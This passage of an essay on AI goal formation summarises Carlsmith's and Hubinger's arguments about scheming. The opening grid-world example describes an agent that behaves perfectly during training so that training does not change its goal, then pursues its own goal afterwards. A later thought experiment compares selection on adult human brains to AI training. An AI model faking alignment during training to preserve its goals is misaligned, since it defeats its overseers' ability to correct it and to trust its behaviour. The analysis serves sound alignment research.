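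In their example, an agent runs five times on a small grid. The criterion rewards reaching corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B as often as possible. Training lasts for the first two runs, and if the agent goes to B in either of them, training changes its goal to A. An agent that knows all this can go to B in the first run and reach it only once, or go to A in both training runs and then to B in the other three. It therefore serves its own goal better by behaving perfectly during training.

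An AI system that understands its training criterion should therefore behave more in line with it during training, but its good behaviour becomes weaker evidence about its goals. Working directly from the criterion may still be inefficient, even for a system that understands it. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. So an AI system with limited time to think could still do better with proxies, as the worm-hunting bird did.

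Training an agent that knows the criterion doesn't clearly favour crisp agency either. To scheme, the agent on the grid needs a goal that lasts from one run to the next and enough restraint to wait. Carlsmith finds it somewhat plausible that this kind of scheming takes more goal-directedness than other ways of earning reward. But an agent that just likes corner A does equally well in training with much less reasoning.

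### Selection on adult brains

Carlsmith combines several of these differences in a thought experiment in which human technology stays at its present level while natural selection continues for a vastly longer time. The people who come to dominate might value inclusive fitness for itself, value something close to it, such as having as many children as possible, or have other long-term ambitions and spread their genes to gain the power to pursue them. To bring the case closer to AI training, he then imagines selection acting directly on whole adult brains that can already represent all of these goals, rather than on genes that build brains.

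Such selection could be fast. Suppose children copied their parents' goals exactly, one person in a million aimed at having many descendants and had six children, and everyone else had two. The people with six children would outnumber the rest after 13 generations, or about 325 years. But people in all three of Carlsmith's groups might have six children, so selection would not favor one group over another. The outcome would depend on which goals could most easily develop from the ones people have now.

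Carlsmith notes that people already care about children and family lines, so a small change could make them care mainly about having as many children as possible. But many different long-term ambitions would also give people a reason to want descendants, and one of those ambitions might require an even smaller change. He compares this to a man with ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese restaurants near his house. Any one Mexican restaurant may be as close as any one Chinese restaurant, but the nearest of them all is probably Chinese. Carlsmith has no firm view about which kind of people would win.

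The thought experiment gives good reason to expect that when selection acts directly on minds that understand the criterion, their behaviour, at least, will match it more closely. It gives much less reason to expect clearer goals. Carlsmith distinguishes clean goal-directedness, in which a mind has a separate goal that selection could swap for another, from the messy kind, which is a mix of heuristics, impulses and habits of attention. In a messy mind, selection has to redirect all of these, which is easier if they already produce roughly the behaviour being selected for.

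If technology stopped changing, selection would not have to replace a mix of drives with a single goal. Someone who loved babies, disliked contraception and took pride in a big family could have as many children as someone who planned everything around having descendants, with less thinking. In Ackley and Littman's long-running simulation, inherited habits even replaced the goals through which they were first learned. If technology began to change again, the planner would look for new ways to have descendants, while the baby-lover might stop having children once convincing robot babies existed.
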